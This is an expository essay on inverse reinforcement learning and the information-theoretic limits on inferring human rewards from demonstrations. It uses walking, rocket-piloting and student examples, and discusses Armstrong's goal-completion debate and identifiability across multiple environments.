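# Information limits on inferring human values from observed behaviour

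## Rewards, behaviour and how information is measured

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number for how good each outcome is, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but not for wiping a table or scrambling an egg. IRL instead starts from recordings of people who already do the task well and searches for a reward that accounts for what they did.

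Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to machine learning. Economists had worked on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s, trying for example to infer a worker's preferences from the job offers she accepts. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions of the two models are the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the largest published application they know of is a model of route choice for Google Maps. Its builders fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

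Route choice also gives a simple example of the difficulty. A woman walks to work each morning by the river road, although the street through the town centre would save her ten minutes. She may like the river, or she may want the exercise of a longer walk. Either value would explain every walk she takes, so even ten years of observations would not help show which one she holds if the two roads stayed the same.

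### The parts of the problem

The *environment* is everything about the situation except what she wants. It consists of the states she can be in (each street corner, say), the actions she can take in each state (which way to turn), and the probabilities of moving from one state to another when she takes an action. A *reward function*, R, represents what she values by assigning a number to each pair of state and action. A *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s. Her policy might be to turn towards the river on three mornings out of four.

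A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of her states and actions, such as one morning's walk. Demonstrations are samples from the policy, so an observer who has only a few knows the policy only roughly. Perfect observation of behaviour means knowing the policy exactly, which would in general take infinitely many demonstrations. For this reason, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish "policy observation" from "trajectory observation" in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and regard trajectory observation as more realistic.

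The *decision rule* is the observer's assumption about how a person with a given reward would act. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally, meaning that she always takes an action with the highest expected total of present and future reward, where rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step into the future. Much later work assumes a *soft-optimal* demonstrator, who takes better actions exponentially more often but sometimes takes worse ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy IRL, which uses this rule, as the most popular formulation. The probability π(a|s) that she takes action a in state s is proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the total she can expect if she takes a now and continues to act soft-optimally. If one action's Q is higher than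 another's by 1, she takes it about 2.7 times as often. If a walker chooses the river road on three days in four, its Q is about 1.1 higher than the other road's.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an environment, an assumed decision rule and demonstrations, and returns a reward function. Any other signal about the reward is called a *hint*. Examples include a partly stated reward, a comparison between two outcomes, a label on an action and a remark from a friend.

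### A reward that fits any behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. In the simple case where the reward depends only on the state, let V(s) be the total discounted reward the woman can expect from state s onwards if she keeps to the observed policy. That policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, the expected V of the next state is at least as high after the action she takes as after any other action. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards. The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities and lie within the observer's upper and lower bounds form what Amin and Singh describe as a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that usually contains many reward functions.

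If the reward is the same number c everywhere, then V is c/(1 − γ) in every state and the two sides of every comparison are equal. Every policy is therefore optimal, so a constant reward can explain any behaviour. For example, someone who values everything equally has no reason to prefer the river road to the centre street, or either one to walking in circles.

Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one rules out the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, since a reward that meets the requirement still meets it after being divided by a million. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, explains that they found the requirement insufficient for this reason. Ng and Russell call the problem "degeneracy", and their method deals with it by choosing, among the rewards that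 fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but only because the method adds that preference. The woman's walks give no reason to think that her true reward has a wide margin.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. For example, subtracting 1 from each of the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Both sets represent the same incentives, so a measure of what is unknown should count them as one. The river and the exercise are different incentives. If the town opened a third road, longer than the others and away from the river, whether the woman took it would depend on which of the two she valued.

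A constant reward fits all behaviour only if we assume that the person is exactly optimal. A soft-optimal person with a constant reward would choose at random, taking each action equally often (provided that every state offers the same number of actions). A record of choosing the river walk three times out of four would be evidence against that. Changing the decision rule can therefore remove this degeneracy, but it does not remove ambiguity in general.

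### Where the doubt comes from

Three things can leave an observer unsure of R, and more recordings of the same behaviour cure only one of them.

This kind of doubt comes from having too few demonstrations. A soft-optimal walker who prefers the river road still sometimes takes the centre street, and a single recording may capture one of those walks. Recordings can also end too early. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research from a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, gives an example in which a fragment of a path is consistent with a reward in any of six places. Longer recordings and more of them reduce this doubt, and sample bounds describe how quickly.

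Even endless recordings can only narrow the possibilities to the *identified set*, which contains all the reward functions that would produce exactly the observed policy under the assumed decision rule. Love of the river and the wish for exercise both belong to this set. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, but the policy has only 300 free ones because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The difference of one number per state corresponds to the changes of reward called potential shaping. Rawat and Rust point to a member of the set in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward reproduces her policy perfectly but only restates her habits as numbers, without any reference to rivers or exercise. Kang states the general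 result that when two rewards lead to the same distribution of data, no estimator that uses the data alone can distinguish them.

The identified set depends on an assumed decision rule, and the observer may not know the right one. Suppose the woman has never heard of the street through the centre. *Data for IRL* gives nearly the same example: an observer who assumes the walker knows the shortcut may conclude that something along the longer route rewards her. Changing the assumption about how she decides changes the identified set, and if the assumption is wrong, the set may not contain her true reward. The problem is worse when the observer doesn't know how rational she is, because a puzzling choice can then reflect either an unusual value or an ordinary mistake.

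### Counting in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a unit for measuring how much a piece of evidence reveals about a reward function. The measurement starts with a probability for each candidate reward before any evidence is observed. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer.

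*Entropy* measures how uncertain such a distribution leaves the observer. The usual symbol for it is H, but H is also the natural letter for a hint, so write

Ent(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r),

where the sum runs over the candidate rewards r and p(r) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely rewards make 1 bit of uncertainty, four make 2, a thousand make about 10, and a certainty makes none. One bit is what an observer learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

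Let Ent(R|D) be the entropy that remains, on average, once the observer has the demonstrations D. *Mutual information* is the difference:

I(R;D) = Ent(R) − Ent(R|D).

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which D reduces uncertainty about R. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when D and R are statistically independent. Because it is an average, a single odd recording may still leave an observer less sure about R than before.

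*Conditional mutual information* applies the same subtraction to an observer who already has something in hand:

I(R;H|D) = Ent(R|D) − Ent(R|D,H).

The value of a hint H, given demonstrations D, is the conditional mutual information I(R;H|D), which measures how much further H reduces uncertainty about R for someone who already has D. The unconditional I(R;H) would be the wrong measure because it also counts information that the demonstrations already provide.

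A hint is often worth less once the demonstrations are known, and it is never worth more if the hint and the demonstrations each depend on the reward and have no other connection. But a hint about how to *read* the demonstrations can be worth more once they are known. Suppose a faulty recorder has a one-half probability of swapping the two roads throughout the log. Neither the log nor a note on whether the swap took place gives any information about the woman's values on its own. Together they give as much as a clean log, so the note has zero value alone and positive value given D. Hints about a person's decision rule can work in the same way.

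All these figures depend on the observer's initial probabilities. They do not measure how important the answer is, so a bit about a trivial preference counts the same as a bit about a serious one. The arithmetic is simplest when the list of candidates is finite. Specifying exactly a reward that could be any real number would take infinitely many digits, and its entropy in the sense above is infinite, but a given set of demonstrations can still supply a finite amount of information about it.

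### Four possible rewards

Suppose the woman has one of four rewards, each with probability 1/4: she cares about the river view, exercise, the shop windows in the centre, or speed. The observer's uncertainty is 2 bits. She prefers the river road under either of the first two rewards and the centre street under either of the last two. If the preference is equally strong in every case, her policy is identical within each pair. Unlimited demonstrations therefore give the observer 1 bit of information by establishing which pair contains her reward, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains however long the observer watches.

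Suppose a neighbour offers to say which road she prefers. An observer with unlimited demonstrations has already found the pair this would identify, so the hint gives him no new information. A colleague instead offers to say whether she cares about the surroundings of her walk (the view or the shop windows) or its length (exercise or speed). Once the observer knows that she prefers the river road, "surroundings" leaves only the view and "length" leaves only exercise, so the colleague's hint supplies the missing bit. Before any walks have been recorded, however, each hint provides 1 bit.

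The observer's information about the woman's preference increases gradually with the number of recorded walks. Suppose she takes the road she prefers on three days in four, independently from day to day, and the observer knows this. One recorded walk then gives him only 0.19 bits, and two give him 0.33.

| Recorded walks | Bits about R from the walks | Value of the neighbour's hint (which road) | Value of the colleague's hint (surroundings or length) |
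|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neighbour's hint substitutes for recordings, so it adds a good deal when the observer has few of them and nothing once the observer has enough. The colleague's hint is equally useful however many recordings the observer has, because walks on these two roads give no information about what that hint reveals. People who disagree about whether hints add much may be thinking of different rows or columns of this table.

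### What computation can and cannot add

It is tempting to think that a cleverer algorithm could squeeze the missing bit out of the recordings. The *data-processing inequality* rules this out. Let Z be the result of any computation on the demonstrations D, with random numbers allowed so long as they have no connection to the reward. Then

I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;D).

No computation on D yields more information about R than D contains. Let Z be the output of such a computation. Z adds no information about R to what D already provides, so D and Z together carry exactly I(R;D) bits about R. Z alone cannot carry more than D and Z together, so I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;D).

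A larger model does not change which rewards the data can rule out. Adversarial IRL, for example, aims to separate an expert's reward from the other influences on her behaviour by training two neural networks against each other, one to imitate her and one to distinguish the imitation from her actual behaviour. Kang shows that if training reaches its optimum in a deterministic environment, the method recovers the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists had long known how to estimate from a table of choice frequencies. Recovering a reward from these requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state. Whenever an algorithm returns a single reward from an identified set with many members, the extra precision comes from assumptions like these or from data other than D.

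Any hint that someone could have computed from the demonstrations, such as a summary of them or a list of the rewards that fit them, therefore has a value of exactly zero. It may still be very useful because it can save computation, which this value does not measure.

A larger example shows how great the difference can be. In this one, there are 2²⁰ candidate rewards, about a million, which behaviour sorts into 1,024 groups of 1,024. An observer who knows the policy exactly has 10 of the 20 bits needed to identify the reward, since the policy determines the group. But to find the group, the observer may have to work out the policy that each candidate would produce and compare it with the observed one. A list of the rewards in the right group would add no bits, but it would save the observer up to a million such calculations. Each calculation can also take many operations. Rawat and Rust note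 that one step of policy iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy, takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states, which for a thousand states is on the order of a billion.

Econometrics has an example of this. The older way to estimate a reward from choices, the nested fixed point method, solves the whole decision problem again for every trial value of the reward's parameters. In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed replacing these repeated solutions with a table of how often people chose each action in each state. Rawat and Rust explain that when the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the heavy computation reduces to solving K + 1 systems of linear equations once at the start. The assumption about features adds information because it excludes many rewards in advance. The table comes from the same recordings, so its value as a hint is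 zero, but it still removes most of the computation. It also makes the estimated reward less accurate, because errors in the frequencies carry over.

Mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing time could learn, and real observers can learn far less. If six continuous quantities describe the situation and a grid divides each into 100 points, the environment has a trillion states, too many for any method that has to list them all. With that many states, whether the observer reaches an answer may depend on a hint that adds zero bits of information, such as one the observer could have worked out with unlimited computing time.

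## The claim that a hint adds little information

A person could state part of what she wants and let a machine infer the rest by watching people do the task well. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, called this "goal completion" in a series of forum posts of the same name. One reader objected that the stated part was only a hint and, in terms of information, did not make the inference much easier. The objection raises the broader question of how much a stated reward helps an observer who already has the demonstrations.

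### A rocket with an incomplete goal

Armstrong's example is a rocket that must carry a passenger to a space station and come to rest there. Position and velocity are whole numbers, and on each turn the rocket can change its velocity by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3. The machine knows the physics completely. Its stated reward is −1 for every turn before docking, which favours docking quickly. The true reward includes two more penalties that the machine isn't told about: 10 for an acceleration of ±2, which is uncomfortable, and 1,000 for an acceleration of ±3, which kills the passenger. The machine also has recordings of human pilots, who fly perfectly and never use either of these accelerations.

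The machine's model of the rocket includes a variable for whether the passenger is alive and another for whether the dice are still attached to the windshield, since they fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. Neither variable changes in the recordings, though of the two, only the passenger's life matters. The model has no variable for discomfort. In a discussion of *Goal completion* on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong described the reasoning he hoped the machine would follow. Given the stated goal, the pilots ought to use accelerations of ±3. They don't, and ±3 leads to a state where the passenger is dead, so that state probably carries a penalty. They also avoid ±2, which leads to no special state, so there the penalty must be for the acceleration itself.

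A commenter there suggested a way to tell the passenger from the dice. Killing the passenger would shorten the trip but overshooting the station would not, so the pilots give up time to keep the passenger alive and nothing to keep the dice. Economists call the value of relaxing a limit by one unit its shadow price, and only limits that hold someone back have one. The commenter imagined a machine that reports an unstated penalty of "at least n units" on strong acceleration, then asks whether the limit is real or the experts just lacked creativity.

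### The critic's case

The critic saw no meaningful difference between goal completion and ordinary IRL, except that in goal completion the machine starts with a wrong preliminary reward. The critic argued that it would be more natural to treat everything the person says as evidence. The machine could learn how people's utterances relate to their goals, or it could model the person as speaking for a purpose and taking into account how the machine will react. In the second approach, saying "hurry" is an action like turning left, and it is evidence about her goals in the same way a trajectory is.

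Other researchers have since generalised this view. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, in light of her reward. Stated rewards also fit this interpretation. Cooperative IRL, which the critic had in mind, treats the person and the machine as players with a shared goal that only the person knows at first. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise it, described learning from a stated reward as one example of the games it covers.

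The critic drew two conclusions, a moderate one and a strong one. The strong one is that if cooperative IRL with language works, the hint does not make the problem easier at all. Let U be everything the person has said. The stated reward H is part of U, so

I(R;H|D,U) = 0.

This is correct, but only because the observer's evidence already includes the hint. Classifying the sentence "each turn costs 1" as evidence rather than as a hint doesn't change how much anyone can learn from it. The moderate conclusion, that a stated reward adds little information beyond the *trajectories* (I(R;H|D) is small), has more content.

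Armstrong conceded that modelling utterances would be the right approach with extreme computing power, provided that someone had correctly grounded the evidence about goals. But he wanted to know what "lesser agents" could learn from a partial goal. The critic answered that IRL algorithms already solve the problem in principle, so Armstrong's worry must be that they fail when the AI is weak. In that case, the critic said, Armstrong should take the algorithms he expected to fail and show that some modification improves their performance in practice.

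Asking for experimental evidence seems fair, since only an experiment can show whether a hint saves a particular learner any work. *Masked IRL* (2025) reports roughly this kind of experiment. A robot arm with seven joints learns from demonstrations, which show how to do the task, and from conversational instructions, which indicate which parts of the surroundings matter. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods, but those methods also used language, so the figure measures the gain from using language better rather than the gain from adding it.

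### What the pilots' flights establish

The rocket example is simple enough that we can check the moderate conclusion by hand. In the second *Goal completion* post about it, the rocket starts at rest 36 squares from the station. We leave out accelerations of ±3 for now and count every turn equally, although Armstrong discounts later turns.

The pilots accelerate by 1 for six turns and cover 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 squares. They then brake by 1 for six turns and cover 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21, for a total of 36 squares in 12 turns. (The post also gives 13 turns at one point, but the total is 12.) A machine that had only the stated reward would use ±2 and arrive in nine turns. Eight turns would be too few, because the highest possible speeds of 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4 and 2 cover only 32 squares.

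Let c be the discomfort penalty for one ±2 acceleration. If the pilots fly optimally, no faster trip is better than theirs, so the discomfort penalty on each faster trip must be at least as large as the benefit of the time it saves.

| Length of trip | Fewest ±2 accelerations | Turns saved | Implied value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | 0 | 0 | No limit |
| 11 turns | 2 | 1 | At least 1/2 |
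| 10 turns | 3 | 2 | At least 2/3 |
| 9 turns | 5 | 3 | At least 3/5 |

The ten-turn trip gives the tightest lower limit on c. Speeds of 2, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 add up to 36 and require two accelerations of +2 at the start and one of −2 at the end. This trip has a total penalty of 10 + 3c, against 12 for the gentle trip the pilots fly, so c must be at least 2/3. The true value of c is 10. The pilots would fly the same way if c were 0.7 or a million, so their flights put no upper limit on it, and another thousand recordings of the same trip would not help.

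The hint contributed little to this result. An observer might know that only docking, time and strong acceleration can matter, but have been told nothing about their values. If t is the penalty for each turn, the same comparison gives c ≥ 2t/3. A negative t is impossible because pilots who gained from every turn in flight would never dock. The stated reward adds only that t isn't zero, and it fixes the unit of measurement, which doesn't affect behaviour. So the critic is right about the hint in this example. In his post, Armstrong calls the goal completion algorithm "trivial" when the machine already knows every feature that might matter.

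But the stated reward was uninformative because it concerned the value of time, and the flights had already given nearly as much information about that. Much remained unknown about how bad the different accelerations were. If ±3 is available again, a machine that followed the stated reward alone would reach the station in seven turns, with three accelerations of +3, one turn of coasting and three of −3. The flights show that ±3 has a penalty of at least 1.5, because using it once at each end of the trip is enough to arrive in nine turns. They don't show whether ±3 is worse than ±2. No plan can save more than five turns, so any two penalties above 5 would explain why the pilots avoided both. Penalties of 10 for ±2 (discomfort) and 1,000 for ±3 (death) fit the flights perfectly, and so do 1,000 for discomfort and 10 for death. A machine that settled on the second pair would choose a fatal acceleration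 over an uncomfortable one if it had to use one of them.

Armstrong suggests asking an actuary, who may already have computed how people trade discomfort or injury against death. A figure of 100 to 1 would settle the ranking. c could still be anything from 2/3 upwards, but the figure would supply a comparison missing from all these recordings. It is also a partial statement of the reward, which is the kind of hint the critic thought added little.

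### When flights are few or noisy

Armstrong expected partial goals to be most useful when the machine has few trajectories, when several rewards would lead to the same trajectories, or when people behave inconsistently. He did not claim that they always help. In his example of inconsistency, people sometimes act as though a life is worth more than $5.8 million and sometimes as though it is worth less. If they have settled on $5.8 million, a machine given that figure can dismiss the variation as noise instead of fitting a reward to it.

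These conditions differ in how long the help lasts, as the third *Goal completion* post about the rocket illustrates. Armstrong enlarges the station to five squares and adds a 5 per cent chance that the engine delivers one unit of acceleration less than the pilot asked for. A pilot then brakes by 1 on two successive turns, although braking once by 2 would have been enough. She may dislike braking by 2, or she may have tried it and the engine fell short. Suppose the observer initially considers the second explanation, which needs one preference fewer, 100 times as likely. One such flight divides those odds by about 20, leaving them at 5 to 1. A second brings them to about 1 to 4, making dislike the more likely explanation. If the pilot said that she hates hard braking, the observer would settle the matter only a few flights sooner.

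Other explanations are harder to tell apart. In another of Armstrong's cases, the pilot speeds up for one more turn when the risk of engine trouble makes it wiser to start braking. She may not want to dock at all, she may be overconfident, or her hand may have slipped. Armstrong suggests watching what she does next, since a pilot whose hand slipped will try to undo the mistake, while an overconfident one will carry on and scramble at the end. A commenter suggested that the pilot may simply not mind hard braking very much. If a turn of hard braking carries a penalty of 10 and any other turn a penalty of 1, a gamble that saves a turn is worth taking if the chance of having to brake hard is below 11 per cent.

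Armstrong used signals other than flights to make some distinctions. His pilot presses harder on the accelerator during Wagner without noticing it. Another recording of her speeding up during the "Ride of the Valkyries" would not help show whether she really prefers to fly fast to Wagner, so the machine offers to tell her in advance which music will play. A pilot with a genuine preference would want to know, because it would affect her plans.

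### What connects a stated reward to the true one

A commenter on LessWrong raised a more basic difficulty. The machine treats its stated reward as incomplete, and the missing part could be anything. The true reward might, for example, also include +2 for every turn. Added to the stated −1, this makes +1 a turn, so the best plan would be never to arrive. The machine could still learn how the pilots fly, but the stated reward would be "no help at all" in learning this. Armstrong agreed and said he hoped to build up to the problem within his model.

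The pilots do dock, so their flights are evidence against this particular +2. But the objection still holds, because all the information then comes from the flights. A stated reward carries information about the true one only if the observer assumes some connection between them. The commenter proposed that the two should agree closely in situations that people have thought about, as "+1 per paper clip" does for someone running a paper clip factory.

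*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns a similar idea into a formula. A designer with true reward w\* chooses a stated reward w̃ for a particular training environment, with probability

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces there).

The number β measures how carefully she chooses. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the same assumption in words: a designer is likely to choose a stated reward if it leads to good behaviour in training. The assumption doesn't cover behaviour outside training.

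Suppose the rocket's designer chose "−1 per turn" with ±2 accelerations available in training. Armstrong's nine-turn plan uses eight of them, so its true penalty is 9 + 80 = 89, against 12 for the gentle trip. Under this rule, even with a β of only 0.1, she would be about 2,200 times as likely to state the full reward as the incomplete one. An observer who applies the rule should therefore take her statement as evidence that discomfort carries little or no penalty, which is false. If the training rocket could only manage accelerations of −1, 0 and 1, the incomplete reward would produce perfect behaviour there, and the observer should conclude nothing about whether ±2 accelerations are penalised. Her statement and the true reward are the same in both cases, so the observer has to know which accelerations she had in mind for training.

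Combining several statements requires a further assumption. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer states a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method assumes that each statement depends only on the true reward and its own environment. If the designer copied a mistake from one statement into the next, that assumption would be false, and the observer would count the repeated mistake as independent evidence.

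Stated rewards are in no worse a position than demonstrations, because an observer must also assume a decision rule to interpret a flight. The critic's preferred approach depends on such an assumption too. Commenting on Stuart Armstrong's later post about the weaknesses of IRL, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended models in which a person's utterances are effects of her underlying preferences. But he also wrote that specifying how observations relate to preferences is "very difficult", and that he doubted whether anyone could build such a model. Treating utterances as ordinary evidence puts words and actions in one framework, but the hardest part, specifying how they relate to preferences, remains to be done.

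### What "in principle" takes for granted

The critic's argument began from the premise that IRL algorithms solve the problem in principle. How much follows from this depends on what it means to solve it. No hint can remove more uncertainty than the demonstrations leave behind:

I(R;H|D) ≤ Ent(R|D).

If solving the problem means identifying the true reward, then no uncertainty about the reward remains, Ent(R|D) is zero, and no hint can add information, but this argument assumes its conclusion. On a weaker reading, an algorithm solves the problem if it finds some reward that reproduces what the pilots do. That is far more plausible, but it allows the reward under which discomfort is a hundred times worse than death, and a hint that ruled out this reward could be very useful.

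A defender of the critic could answer that the task was only to reproduce the pilots' behaviour. This is right for a rocket that always makes the same trip, and every reward in the identified set is then equally good. But Armstrong was thinking of a machine that will leave its training environment, and he gave this as a reason for wanting help in choosing among rewards that fit equally well.

Even the weaker reading requires the algorithm to consider the right kind of reward. Armstrong tried a standard IRL method that adjusts a policy until its average features, such as time in flight and time docked, match those of the experts. He removed ±3 and gave the method no feature for discomfort. The known features and their stated weights imply a nine-turn trip, so the method can't match the pilots' twelve. If it can also use the opposite weights, under which flying is good and docking is bad, it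 finds a match by mixing two policies. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it docks in nine turns with probability γ³, or about 73 per cent, and otherwise never docks. Its averages equal the pilots' exactly, but it never makes their twelve-turn trip.

Armstrong points out that more data would not have fixed this, because the machine lacks a feature. It could try a separate feature for every combination of state and action, but there are 50,000 of them, and the resulting reward would probably fit the recordings too closely to be trusted elsewhere. He suggests starting from a short list of plausible features, perhaps "any acceleration of ±2", or "+2" first and then "−2" when "+2" proves insufficient. The machine could also ask a person whether a candidate feature makes sense. An IRL method that includes the right candidates from the start avoids the failure, but then someone has already supplied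 information that was not in the flights.

The premise also assumes that the observer knows how the pilots make decisions. But Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* argues that a machine must understand people's biases to infer their preferences well enough to outperform them, and that understanding those biases seems very hard even with infinite data. Armstrong later developed a version of this concern into an impossibility result.

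For perfect pilots, though, Armstrong suggested watching them in an emergency, which requires neither an actuary nor a new feature. Suppose the rocket is carrying urgently needed medicine, and the observer knows that each turn now carries a penalty of 18 instead of 1. With the true penalties, the best trip takes ten turns and uses ±2 three times, for a total of 180 + 30 = 210. The gentle trip takes twelve turns, for a total of 216. Because the pilots prefer the ten-turn trip to the gentle one, c can be at most 12, and because they prefer it to a nine-turn trip that uses ±2 five times, c must be at least 9. They also prefer it to a nine-turn trip with one ±3 at each end, so the penalty for ±3 must be at least 22.5. A single flight under different conditions thus bounds the discomfort penalty from above and shows that the pilots rank death as worse than discomfort, neither of which any number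 of ordinary flights could do.

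## The claim that varied behaviour is enough if the decision rule is known

Armstrong's pilots revealed more about their values in one emergency flight than in any number of ordinary ones. An observer might therefore do without hints and instead watch people in a wider range of situations. On this view, the ambiguity comes from seeing a person in only one environment. If we know how she turns rewards into choices, and we also see her in a second environment that differs enough from the first, her behaviour determines her reward up to a constant, and a hint about the reward would add almost nothing.

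### What one environment leaves open

Suppose that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the observer knows her policy π exactly. Let v(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b), summed over the actions b, be the *soft value* of state s. It is never lower than the best Q available in that state, and never higher by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. Since she takes action a with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a),

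log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s).

Q is the reward she gets now plus the discounted soft value of the next state s′, averaged over where the action might lead:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)].

Combining the two lines gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except v, and any v gives a reward for which π is soft-optimal. To show this, we pick an arbitrary number v(s) for each state and calculate r from the formula. Adding γ E[v(s′)] to both sides gives r + γ E[v(s′)] = log π(a|s) + v(s). If we take exponentials and sum over the actions, the right-hand side becomes exp v(s), because the probabilities add up to one. The arbitrary numbers therefore satisfy the equation that defines the soft value, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. So v is the soft value for the reward we calculated from it, and π is the soft-optimal policy.

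Behaviour in one environment therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. Econometricians reached this result first. John Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines used an equivalent model of choice. Kang credits the classical result on what such choices can identify to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the version above for machine learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

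The formula also shows how any two members of the identified set differ. If one comes from v and the other from v′, let Φ = v − v′. The second reward equals the first plus

γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

This change is *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential. It has no effect on behaviour because its total over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on depends only on where she starts. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). She gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁ and loses the same amount on leaving it. The later terms cancel in the same way, so only −Φ(s₀) remains.

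Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping the reward preserves optimal behaviour. In a single environment, other changes to the reward can also preserve the behaviour of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, but Cao and colleagues prove that only shaping preserves the behaviour of a soft-optimal one.

### Two rewards for one student

A student spends each hour in the library (state A) or the café (state B), and then either stays or switches. Her discount factor is 0.5. She stays with probability 0.8 when she is in the library and 0.5 when she is in the café. Both of these rewards produce exactly that behaviour:

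| | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward (v = 0 in both states) | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Second reward (v = 0.446 in A, 1.386 in B) | 0 | −1.856 | 0 | 0.470 |

The first row contains the logarithms of her choice probabilities. The second can be checked by calculating its Q values. Staying in the library has a Q of 0 + 0.5 × 0.446 = 0.223, and switching has a Q of −1.856 + 0.5 × 1.386 = −1.163. The difference is 1.386, the logarithm of 4, so she stays four times as often as she leaves. In the café, both actions have a Q of 0.693, so she is equally likely to do either.

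Under the first reward, she prefers staying an hour in the library to staying an hour in the café. Under the second, she likes the two places equally, but she enjoys the walk to the library and dislikes the walk back. We could not tell which reward is right even with years of records from the same library and café.

A change in how much the future matters would distinguish the two rewards. Suppose that her discount factor of 0.5 reflects a one-half chance that both buildings close for the day after each hour, and that longer opening times raise the discount factor to 0.9. Under the first reward, her behaviour stays the same, because the soft value is zero in both states at any discount factor and she has no reason to care where she will be next. Under the second reward, she now stays in the library with probability 0.702 and in the café with probability 0.629.

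This is also a reason to be careful with the first reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, who ignores the future, which amounts to setting v to a constant. In this example, the resulting reward would predict the same habits regardless of the opening hours.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose that the observer sees the student under both sets of opening hours and finds that she does change her habits to 0.702 and 0.629. Let g be the soft value of the café minus that of the library when γ is 0.5, and let g′ be the same gap when γ is 0.9. These are the unknowns that matter. Each recording gives its own expression for the same difference in reward:

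- The reward for staying in the café minus that for staying in the library is −0.47 + 0.5g from the first recording and −0.11 + 0.1g′ from the second.
- In the café, the reward for staying minus that for switching is −0.5g from the first recording and 0.53 − 0.9g′ from the second.

Setting the two expressions in each line equal gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution g = 0.94 and g′ = 1.11. She therefore likes staying in the two places equally and prefers walking to the library over staying in the café by 0.47, as in the second reward. Neither recording could have shown this alone, since each contains a gap that the observer can't see.

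The general method is the same. Each environment gives an expression for r in terms of its own unknown soft values, and subtracting one from the other removes r. What remains is a system of linear equations, one for each pair of state and action, in two unknowns per state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the question of whether this system has a unique solution into a test that a computer can run. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

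[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the blocks. If |S| is the number of states, the resulting matrix has 2|S| columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank, the number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1.

The rank can never reach 2|S|, because behaviour in any pair of environments can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. Adding c to every reward raises the soft value of every state by c/(1 − γ₁) in the first environment and c/(1 − γ₂) in the second. All of the student's options improve equally, so her behaviour doesn't change. This shift corresponds to a combination of the matrix's columns that always equals zero, and the condition requires that it be the only such combination.

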